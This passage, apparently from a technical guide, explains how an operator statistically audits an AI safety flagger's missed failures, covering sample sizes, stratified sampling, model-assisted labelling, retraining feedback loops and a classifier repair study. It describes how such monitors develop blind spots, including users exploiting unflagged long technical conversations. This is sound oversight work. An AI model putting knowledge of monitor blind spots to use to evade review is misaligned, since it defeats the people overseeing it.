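The corrected values in the first row were close to the truth on average, but any single study could have been far from it. The 5,000 patients in that row gave about as much precision as 100 fully checked ones. The last two rows matter most for an operator. Checking 10% of patients evenly worked better than checking 60% while neglecting those with low results, because the correction needs enough verified cases among the patients whom the test passed.

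Published studies have had the same problem. Cronin and Vickers describe a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test on 435 women, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. None of the women who tested negative and then had the definitive check had the disease. One such case would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study found 32 false negatives, and finding 25 instead would have raised its estimate only from 65% to 68%.

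*Bootstrapping*, which measures uncertainty by redrawing samples from the data already collected, doesn't help when reviewers find no false negatives. Every redrawn sample will also have none, so the estimated sensitivity is always 100%. The operator then needs another way to estimate how many failures might remain.

### When reviewers find no failures

If the true failure rate among unflagged outputs is *r*, the chance that *n* random readings contain no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

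(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the *rule of three*. If the operator reads 1,000 outputs and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In the shared example, there could still be as many as 2,970 misses, which would mean a recall of only 40%.

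The rule can also give the sample size needed to show a target recall. To show that recall is at least 90%, the operator must show that the flagger missed no more than 222 failures, given that it caught 2,000. This is 0.0224% of the 990,000 unflagged outputs, so the operator would need to read about 3 / 0.000224, or 13,400, of them. At two minutes each, this would take about 450 hours. A weekly audit of 1,000 outputs would reach that total in 14 weeks if the flagger and the traffic stayed the same.

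Those 13,400 readings must all be clean, and even a good flagger will often fail such a test. One with a true recall of 95% misses about 105 failures a week. The chance that none of them appears among 13,400 readings is only 24%. An operator can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures and reading more:

| Failures allowed | Readings needed to show recall of at least 90% | Chance that a flagger with 95% recall passes |
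|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,400 | 24% |
| 1 | 21,100 | 34% |
| 2 | 28,000 | 43% |
| 5 | 46,800 | 62% |

The operator has to choose a row before seeing any verdicts. Suppose it plans for no failures, finds one, and then extends the sample to 21,100 to try to pass under the next row. A flagger with a recall of just under 90% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow an audit to adapt as verdicts come in, but only under a rule fixed in advance with a known error rate.

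They also prove that no other method can do much better without further assumptions. Suppose an audit is meant to rule out *m* or more misses, and the flagger has missed nothing. If *m* of the *N*₀ unflagged outputs, chosen at random, were turned into failures, reviewers who read *T* unflagged outputs would have at most an *mT* / *N*₀ chance of reading one of them. When that chance is small, reviewers will usually see the same results as before, and the operator will wrongly conclude that there are fewer than *m* misses. To keep the risk of this error at 5% and still pass a perfect flagger 95% of the time, reviewers must read at least 0.9 × *N*₀ / *m* unflagged outputs on average. For the 90% recall target, that is about 4,000.

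The simple random audit needs about three times this minimum. The proof covers audits that use earlier readings to choose what to read next, and audits that also include every flagged output. It also covers audits guided by the flagger's score, because the guarantee has to hold wherever the failures are.

### Rare disasters

The Next Web reported on 133 million contractor exchanges. If people had read 3,000 of them and found no failures, there could still have been up to 133,000 failures in the full set. Ruling out 100 or more failures would take about 3.9 million readings with none found, or some 65 years of full-time work at two minutes each. By the minimum above, even an ideal audit would need about 1.2 million readings. To be 95% confident that there were no failures, people would have to read 95% of the exchanges and find none.

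Random audits therefore can't replace a targeted search for very rare disasters. They are better at finding failures common enough that reviewers can expect to see several in the sample.

The same arithmetic looks much more favourable when failures are common. For their comprehension audits of AI research, Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen contributions auditors must examine to have a given chance of finding at least one failure. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last two apply the same formula to rates more typical of unflagged outputs:

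| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Seventeen audits every three months may be enough to notice that the people responsible for a laboratory's projects no longer understand a quarter of them. This tests whether a problem exists, but it doesn't precisely measure how common the problem is. An operator who reads 2,302 unflagged outputs and finds one failure knows that the flagger misses some failures, but the 95% interval for the failure rate among unflagged outputs runs from about 0.001% to 0.24%.

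The calculation assumes random selection and independent failures. Drawing each output separately satisfies both assumptions. An operator who draws 100 accounts and reads ten outputs from each has 1,000 readings, but failures tend to cluster in the same accounts. In the extreme case, where an account's outputs are either all failures or all sound, those 1,000 readings give no more information than 100 independent ones.

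Bodkin and colleagues suggest relying on signs of risk to find problems early when failure rates are low. An operator can do this and still estimate the total number of failures, as long as outputs without those signs also have a known chance of being selected.

### Stratified sampling by score

Every output already has a score from the flagger, which is a sign of its risk. In *stratified sampling*, the operator divides the unflagged outputs into groups by score, draws a random sample from each, and estimates the misses in each group separately. If group *h* contains *N*ₕ outputs, and the operator reads *n*ₕ of them and finds *k*ₕ failures, the estimated total number of misses is the sum of *N*ₕ × *k*ₕ / *n*ₕ over the groups.

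As with YouTube's bands of views, the scores don't have to be accurate for the estimate to be right on average. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) stratifies AI models' answers by the models' stated confidence. Its estimates are unbiased even though that confidence was often far too high.

Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged outputs score just below the threshold and 2% of them are failures, while the other 950,000 have a failure rate of 0.02%. That makes 800 misses in the first group and 190 in the second, or 990 in all. The operator can read 2,000 of these outputs. *Neyman allocation*, the best way to divide these readings, gives each group a share proportional to *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ, where *N*ₕ is the number of outputs in the group and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of their verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts with failure rate *r*ₕ, *S*ₕ is √(*r*ₕ(1 − *r*ₕ)).

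Multiplying the near-threshold group's size by its spread gives 40,000 × 0.14 = 5,600. The other group's spread is only 0.0141, but the group is so large that its product is about 13,430. The two products total about 19,030, so the near-threshold group should get 5,600 / 19,030 of the readings, or about 590, and the other group about 1,410.

| Readings near the threshold | Readings elsewhere | Standard error of estimated misses |
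|---|---|---|
| Left to chance (one random sample of 2,000) | | 700 |
| 80 | 1,920 | 694 |
| 590 | 1,410 | 426 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 460 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 1,350 |

An operator would need about 5,400 readings in a single random sample to match the 426 in the third row. Reading in proportion to group size, as in the second row, gains almost nothing. Giving nearly all the readings to the suspicious group is worse than not stratifying, because each failure found elsewhere then represents 9,500 others.

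The best way to divide labels among groups depends on the data. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, with 200 human labels per audit. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers of labels per confidence group, 2.46 with labels allocated in proportion to group size, and 2.41 with the best possible allocation. Equal allocation did worse because most answers fell into a few large groups, which received too few labels. In the operator's example, equal allocation does well because 4% of the unflagged outputs contain 81% of the misses.

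Reading only outputs near the threshold would again leave failures in the other group unmeasured. Reviewers would estimate about 800 misses whether that group's failure rate was 0.02% or 1%, and at 1% the estimate would leave out 9,500 misses.

Even the best allocation gives limited protection against that. With 1,410 readings and a failure rate of 0.02%, reviewers will find no failures in the larger group about three times in four. The estimate for that group is then zero, and so is its estimated standard error. By the rule of three, the group could still contain about 2,020 misses. Stratifying makes the estimate more precise if failures are concentrated where the flagger suspects them, but otherwise it barely lowers the upper bound on misses. An operator who worries mainly about blind spots should give the low-scoring group more readings than Neyman allocation assigns it.

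The operator also doesn't know the failure rates in advance, and usually has to estimate them from a small pilot sample. If the pilot finds no failures in a group, the formula treats the group's spread as zero and assigns it no further readings. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) avoids this by using the rule of three in such groups. If the operator reads 500 outputs from the larger group in a pilot and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.6% (3/500). Putting that rate into the formula sends about 93% of the next readings to this group, so the allocation now reflects the operator's uncertainty about it.

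With the rates in the example, the number of readings needed for a chosen standard error is (the sum of *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ, divided by that standard error)². A standard error of 200 misses requires about 9,100 readings in a stratified sample, or 24,500 in a single random sample.

### Using a model to label the rest

A language model could label all 990,000 unflagged outputs for much less than people would charge. Its labels contain errors, but the operator can estimate those errors from a random subset that people also read. This is called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, the estimate of misses is

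(outputs the model marks as failures) + (*N*₀ / *n*) × (failures people find in the sample − outputs the model marks in the sample)

Suppose the model marks 5,740 unflagged outputs as failures. People read a random sample of 2,000 from all the unflagged outputs and find 2 failures, where the model marked 12. The model marked 10 too many in the sample, which scales up to 4,950 across all the unflagged outputs, so the estimate is 5,740 − 4,950 = 790 missed failures.

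This is the doubly robust formula from earlier, with the model's labels as the predictions. The formula failed on the review record because unflagged outputs had no chance of human review. When every output has some chance of review, the human verdicts correct the predictions, however inaccurate the predictions are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is right on average for any sample size. If the model misses the same kinds of failures as the flagger, people can still find them in the random subset, where each one adds 495 to the estimated total.

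Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, the method doesn't require separate estimates of the model's sensitivity and specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does estimate those rates, together with the failure rate, from a small set of human labels and a much larger set of machine labels.

The plain version is right on average, but it is more precise than human readings alone only if the model disagrees with people on fewer outputs than there are failures. When 0.1% of unflagged outputs are failures, the model has to agree with people more than 99.9% of the time. At that failure rate, a model that catches 80% of failures and wrongly marks 0.5% of sound outputs more than doubles the standard error compared with human readings alone.

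The remedy is to give the model's labels less weight. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which tests whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit, describes a version that multiplies the model's contribution by a number λ. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human readings, and at λ = 1 it is the plain version. For 990 misses and 2,000 human readings, the standard errors are:

| Model's false alarms among sound outputs | Human readings only | Plain version | Best λ |
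|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 700 | 1,590 | 660 |
| 0.02% | 700 | 443 | 420 |

Only the model with very few false alarms helps much. An operator also has to estimate the best λ from the data, and Choi and colleagues note that doing this with few labels can add a lot of uncertainty. With only two or three failures in the human sample, the operator can hardly tell how often the model catches failures.

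Choi and colleagues also tested the Rogan–Gladen correction with AI models as the judges. They compared the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's error rates with the number needed to measure accuracy directly. The correction saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a model under test on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers, but it was so poor at separating right answers from wrong ones that using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking.

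The comparison favours the judges because it assumes that machine labels are free and unlimited, and that known right and wrong answers are readily available. The method is even less attractive when failures are rare. Choi and colleagues' formula implies that using the judge with 0.5% false alarms would require about eight times as many human labels as direct reading.

It is often better to use the model to decide which outputs people read. The operator can put the outputs it marks in a separate group of a stratified sample and have people read a large share of them, while the unmarked outputs keep a smaller but known chance of selection. However operators use the model, they still need human labels. Farahat shows that for a fixed number of human readings, having the model label more records eventually stops improving precision.

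### Where to spend the next readings

Farahat's study directly addresses whether further human readings should go to flagged or unflagged records. A language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not so that Farahat could study how remote work relates to pay. Judged by the text of the postings, about 95% of those the model flagged as remote were remote, so a check of flagged records would have found little wrong. But the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote, and its labels understated the pay gap by nearly 40%. That error persisted when the model's false alarms were removed and disappeared only when its misses were.

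Farahat therefore recommends piloting on both flagged and unflagged records, then calculating how much each kind of error contributes to the final estimate. The next readings should come from the group that contributes more, or from both groups if the pilot doesn't show which one does.

| Labels under audit | Records read | Share of the error due to misses (90% interval) | Where the next readings go |
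|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 350 | 91% (58% to 99%) | Unflagged |
| Language model plus a rule about location | 350 | 51% (13% to 84%) | Both |
| Simulated, with many random false alarms | 400 | 45% (12% to 80%) | Both |
| The same simulation | 1,500 | 21% (2% to 52%) | Flagged |

In the simulation, misses caused 12% of the error, but the smaller pilot contained only four misses, too few to show this. The result for the LinkedIn labels therefore doesn't always hold, and an operator can't know whether it does without reading some unflagged records.

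The largest group of unflagged postings contained 28,500 with no keyword suggesting remote work. Reviewers read 336 of them and found no remote jobs, which put the rate of remote jobs in the group below 0.9%, or about 250 postings. Before the second round of readings, the upper limit had been 3.3%, or about 940 postings. Although the second round found no remote jobs in this group, its readings there were among the most useful, because each posting read in the group until then had represented about 300 others.

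An operator estimating recall has a simpler choice than Farahat, who was correcting a pay gap. In the shared example, people have read every flagged output, so all further readings should go to unflagged ones. The answer is nearly the same if people have read only a random 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged outputs, because the standard error of the number of failures caught is about 80, compared with about 1,400 for the number of misses estimated from reading 1,000 unflagged outputs. Reading more flagged outputs would make sense only if the operator wanted a better estimate of precision.

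The LinkedIn data also show that missed cases may differ from caught ones. Remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. This was partly because the model tended to overlook brief mentions of remote work in long postings, which were often for better-paid jobs. About two thirds of the error in the pay gap came from which jobs the model missed, and one third from how many it missed. A flagger might likewise catch blunt requests for dangerous help but miss the same requests inside long technical conversations, where the answers could be more useful to an attacker. The operator should have reviewers record how serious each missed failure is, instead of assuming that missed failures are as serious, on average, as caught ones.

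## Repeating the audit and retraining the flagger

An audit measures the flagger and the traffic during the weeks it covers, but both change afterward. Users find new ways of asking, the company replaces the model, and the operator retrains the flagger, often on reviewers' past verdicts. If those verdicts cover only flagged outputs, retraining can lower recall while the review record appears to improve.

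### How retraining on flags hides misses

The loop works like this:

1. The flagger selects outputs, and people label them.
2. The operator trains a new flagger on those labels.
3. The new flagger stops raising the commonest false alarms, and also passes the few real failures that resembled them.
4. Nobody reads what the new flagger passes, so those outputs add no labels to the next round of training.
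5. The operator measures precision on the new flags, sees that it has risen, and starts again.

Suppose the 10,000 weekly flags in the shared example fall into three groups. Questions about weapons account for 4,000 flags and 1,600 failures, medical advice for 3,000 flags and 300 failures, and long technical conversations for 3,000 flags and 100 failures. The flagger also misses 990 failures elsewhere. After the first retraining, the flagger stops flagging the technical conversations, and after the second, it stops flagging medical advice too. Users then discover that technical conversations aren't flagged, and failures there rise from 100 a week to 1,000.

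| Stage | Flags | Confirmed failures | Precision | All failures | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flagger | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 2,990 | 67% |
| After first retraining | 7,000 | 1,900 | 27% | 2,990 | 64% |
| After second retraining | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% | 2,990 | 54% |
| After users adapt | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% | 3,890 | 41% |

Precision doubles while recall falls by more than a third. When the operator made the first decision, to drop technical conversations, the labels showed that it would miss about 100 failures a week as a result. That number has since grown tenfold, but the operator has no evidence of the increase because the last two rows look the same in the review record.

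A retrained flagger may happen to flag some outputs that the old one passed, and reviewers would then label them. But its training data contain none of the 990 original misses, so any improvement on them would be luck.

*A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) describes a fraud detector whose team checks precision in this way. Every business day, one team member reads 10 to 50 randomly chosen flagged emails. Through these checks, the team found that precision had fallen below 80% and quickly fixed the problem. The team learns about misses from customers' reports, so it could overlook a similar fall in recall if customers didn't recognise the fraud.

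### When more data does not help

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that a loop of this kind can stay stuck however long it runs. Their main example is a bank deciding whether to grant loans. They call an update *non-exploring* if the new rule would also refuse everyone the old rule refused.

Suppose the bank's first rule is stricter than the best rule, and the chance that update *t* is exploring is at most δₜ. Then the chance that the bank still hasn't reached the best rule is at least one minus the sum of the δₜ so far. Many learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If every loan the bank grants is repaid, there are no such errors, so every δₜ is zero and the bank never discovers the good borrowers it refuses. Similarly, a flagger with 100% precision can keep missing the same kinds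 of failures however often it is retrained.

Kilbertus and colleagues also simulated a bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid. They drew 10,000 credit scores, applied various starting thresholds, and fitted a model to the repayments that each threshold would reveal. Starting thresholds of 650 or more led to almost useless lending rules, however much data the bank collected. Some lower thresholds led to nearly the best rule, but the bank wouldn't know in advance which ones were low enough.

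Their remedy is an *exploring policy*, one that satisfies positivity. They prove that data from such a policy, with inverse probability weighting, are enough to identify rules arbitrarily close to the best one. The bank can still approve every applicant who looks reliable and randomise only among the rest. Similarly, an operator can read every flagged output and a random sample of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, and Kilbertus and colleagues warn that small selection probabilities make estimates from real samples noisy.

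### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied the losses from this exploration since the 1990s under the name *apple tasting*, the title of a paper by Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000). A learner sees apples one at a time, decides whether to taste or discard each one, and finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) applies this model to fraud checks, where a company finds out whether a transaction was genuine by investigating it. In AI oversight, reading an output corresponds to tasting an apple.

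Suppose a learner that sees every correct answer would make at most *M*₊ false alarms and *M*₋ misses. Long and colleagues show how to convert it into a learner that sees answers only for the apples it tastes. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) report in *Apple Tasting*, the converted learner makes on average at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

mistakes over *T* apples. The second term comes from random tasting. If the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with probability *p*, it makes at most about *pT* unnecessary tastes. It also repeats each miss about 1/*p* times before tasting reveals the error, which adds *M*₋/*p* mistakes. The total of these two costs is smallest when *p* is √(*M*₋/*T*), and it then equals 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

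For 1,000,000 outputs, with *M*₊ = 100 and *M*₋ = 10, the best *p* is 0.32% and the bound is about 6,400 mistakes, compared with 110 for a learner that sees every answer. For 100 million outputs, the best *p* falls to 0.03%, but the number of outputs read at random rises from about 3,200 to 32,000. An operator with more traffic can therefore read a smaller share of it, but should read more outputs in total.

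Raman and colleagues show why a learner can make more mistakes when failures are rare. If every kind of output except one were a failure, the learner could flag everything until its first false alarm and make only one mistake. If only one unknown kind were a failure, the learner would have to keep reading outputs it expected to be sound, and its mistakes could grow with the square root of *T*. AI oversight is much closer to the second case.

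An operator with stored outputs can choose the order in which people read them, which the original model doesn't allow. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, find that choosing the order can greatly reduce mistakes when a fixed rule determines every label exactly. When labels are noisy, as reviewers' verdicts are, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule can still grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

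*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a learning method that doesn't need randomness. According to Devale and colleagues, its bound on mistakes is larger by a factor of about √(log *T*) when labels are noise-free. An operator that also wants to estimate recall still needs to know each output's inclusion probability.

### What another label is worth

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, asks when a decision-maker should stop exploring. The model has one kind of case with a fixed but unknown success rate. When the model is applied to review, a "success" is a failure found, and *c* is the cost of reading one output divided by the value of finding a failure. If the failure rate were known, reading would be worthwhile only at rates above *c*.

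Early readings are more valuable when the failure rate is uncertain. Suppose a reading costs 1 and finding a failure is worth 100, so *c* is 1%. A new kind of output has a 10% chance of failing 5% of the time and a 90% chance of never failing. Its expected failure rate is 0.5%, so a single reading loses money on average. Reading 60 outputs has an expected net cost of 30, but if the failure rate is 5%, there is a 95% chance of finding a failure. The operator could then gain an average of 4 from each further reading. With 10,000 more such outputs to come, the expected gain from those later readings, calculated before the first 60, is about 3,800.

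Wei proves that the minimum estimated success rate at which exploration is worthwhile rises towards *c* as labels accumulate. The later result depends on how the decision-maker values the future:

- If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, it can be best to stop for good. No new labels arrive after that, so the estimate never changes.
- If the aim is to maximise the average reward over an endless future, the best policy always keeps the chance of selection above zero.

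The second result supports permanent audits less than it seems to, because the effort spent on any finite number of readings adds nothing to an average over an infinite run. The better reason to continue is that both results assume a constant success rate, which AI traffic doesn't have. When a new model or a new group of users arrives, earlier clean readings become weaker evidence about current outputs, and a new label becomes more valuable again.

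### How long a new failure goes unnoticed

Suppose a new failure type appears in 0.05% of outputs, or 500 a week in the shared example, and the flagger never catches it. Its rate among the 990,000 unflagged outputs is *r* = 500 / 990,000. If people read *n* random unflagged outputs a week, the chance that they see at least one example within *t* weeks is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿᵗ

With 2,000 readings a week, this is 64% in the first week, 87% within two weeks and 95% within three.

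| Readings per week | Chance of an example in the first week | Weeks until the chance is at least 95% | New failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 12 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 6 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 64% | 3 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 92% | 2 | 1,000 |

The calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every example they read. If they recognise 70%, an audit of 2,000 outputs a week needs five weeks instead of three. OpenAI and Google keep their abuse-monitoring records for less than twelve weeks, so an audit that takes twelve weeks would end after the first outputs of the new type had been deleted.

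Reviewers also need to sort misses by type. If the flagger already misses 990 failures a week, an audit of 2,000 outputs finds about two of them, and the new type raises the average to three. An alarm that required six misses in one week would go off by chance about once in 60 weeks, and would take about 12 weeks on average to detect the increase. Reviewers who recognise the new type on sight would find it in under two weeks on average. The operator can then use that example to search the rest of the log for similar outputs.

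### Audits of untested releases

A similar gap appears when companies release changes to AI products based on offline tests alone. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a rule under which a company releases a change if its offline score improves enough, rejects it if the score falls enough, and runs a live experiment otherwise. The company then learns the effect on users only for the changes it tests live.

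Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, simulated what happens when changes with high offline scores stop helping users. In each period, the simulated company considered 150 changes and released about 19 without an experiment. Its release rule was supposed to keep the share of those releases that did not help or did harm below 10%, but after high scores stopped predicting a benefit, the share reached 31%, or about six releases per period. A monitor that used only the changes selected for experiments detected the shift in 1.7% of runs.

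The remedy was to run experiments on a random 40% of the changes that the rule would otherwise have released untested. These audits detected the break in 96% of runs, a median of 3.5 periods after it began. They reduced bad releases after the break from 59 to 23 per run. Before the break, they caused a false alarm in 2.5% of runs.

The 40% rate shouldn't be applied to output review. In the simulation it amounted to only seven or eight experiments per period, whereas an audit of 2,000 outputs covers 0.2% of unflagged traffic. Each experiment also gives a noisy estimate of how one change affects many users, while a reviewer gives a verdict on one output. The experiments run alongside the release, so they don't delay it.

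Schultzberg assumes that offline scores and effects on users follow a joint normal distribution, so experiments in the middle group are enough to estimate the relationship at higher scores. Lakkaraju and colleagues had no such guarantee for bail, because judges used information missing from the record. In output review, a recorded score may determine selection, as it does in Schultzberg's model, but a smooth curve fitted to the flagged outputs can underestimate failures among low-scoring ones. Schultzberg also proves that, without the normality assumption, the same experimental data are compatible with any rate of bad releases among untested changes. Checking that rate would require random audits.

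### Repairing a classifier with 300 labels

The operator can use the misses found in an audit to improve the flagger. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, test a way to do this with few labels. They leave an existing safety classifier unchanged and add small models, called *probes*, that use the classifier's internal state to estimate whether each verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and another handles "unsafe" ones. If the probe estimates that a verdict is probably wrong, the system reverses it.

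A monitor raises an alarm when the probes' estimates suggest that errors have increased. The operator then labels 300 items from the current mix of traffic, including items the classifier passed, and retrains the probes. A separate set of 300 labels, never used for training, determines whether the update is acceptable. If it isn't, the operator can add training labels up to a total of 1,200.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harmful content entered the traffic of Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier. The method repaired 79 of them, 64 on the first attempt, using a median of 600 labels, including the test block. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, it repaired 87.

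A system counted as "repaired" even if recall was up to five percentage points below its level before the new content arrived and the share of harmless items blocked was up to five points above its earlier level. Among the 79 accepted updates, recall improved in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. Recall measured on a test block had a standard error of three to seven points, so chance could decide a close case. In one episode, a system failed when tested on 300 labels but passed when tested on 2,820.

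The labels came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, instead of people. Failures were also much more common than in the shared example, with 47 unsafe items out of 300 in one test block. If 0.1% of unflagged outputs are failures, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing at least one.

The system collects labels only after an alarm, and the new content made up a median of 11.5% of traffic when the alarm went off. That is about 230 times the rate of the new failure type considered earlier. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several kinds of harmful content in succession, two of the five sequences ended with a kind that raised no alarm. The system therefore collected no labels to show whether that content was doing harm, whereas a regular random audit would have supplied some.

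### Separating training labels from test labels

An operator that trains a new flagger on every miss it has found can't use those misses to measure the flagger fairly. The flagger may flag the exact examples from training but pass similar ones. The operator should therefore set aside a random part of the audit labels before training begins. All outputs from one conversation should go in either the training set or the test set, or the test will contain near-copies of the training examples. Sandoval and Topcu similarly keep all responses to one prompt in the same part of their main dataset.

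Suppose ten weekly audits of 2,000 outputs find 20 misses, and a random half of the labels, including 10 of the misses, goes into the test set. Each of those 10 represents 99 misses a week. If the new flagger catches 6 of them, it would catch about 594 of the 990 weekly misses. Suppose also that, based on held-out labels from the old flags, it would still catch 1,900 of the 2,000 failures that reviewers confirmed each week. Its estimated recall is then 2,494 out of 2,990, or 83%, up from 67% for the old flagger.

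With only ten misses in the test, the 95% confidence interval for that 6 out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%. The estimate will also tend to be too high if the operator tries many versions of the flagger and keeps the one with the best score, so the operator should confirm the chosen version on fresh labels.

The operator should apply inverse probability weighting to the remaining labels. Suppose a training set contains one week's 10,000 flagged outputs and 2,000 audited ones, and the audit found two misses. Without weights, those two misses are 0.1% of the failures in the set. With a weight of 495 each, they make up a third, which matches the share of failures in the traffic that are misses. If the operator sets aside half of the audited labels for testing, the weight of each remaining audited label doubles.

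With these weights, one false alarm in the audit would count as 495 failures, so the operator should do the second reading of apparent misses before training. Combining several weeks of audits gives the flagger more distinct examples and makes it less dependent on any one of them. Examples from customer complaints or targeted searches are also useful for training, but the operator shouldn't add them to the test set because their inclusion probabilities are unknown.

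### Changing the audit rate

An operator can reduce the audit rate after many clean weeks, but should keep it above zero for every product and kind of traffic. A single overall rate may leave small products with almost no readings. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), which applies apple tasting to training software agents, uses a separate sampling scheme for each kind of action because some are much more common than others. An operator could similarly set a minimum number of weekly readings for each product.

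The operator should read outputs at a higher rate after a new model, a new tool, a change in users or a retrained flagger. In the example of the new failure type, reading 6,000 outputs in the first week instead of 2,000 in each of three weeks gives the same 95% chance of finding a case, but two weeks sooner. The operator can plan these increases before each release, and add others when complaints rise or an automated monitor raises an alarm. It should estimate misses separately before and after the change, because pooling them could hide a new problem among months of earlier readings that found fewer failures.
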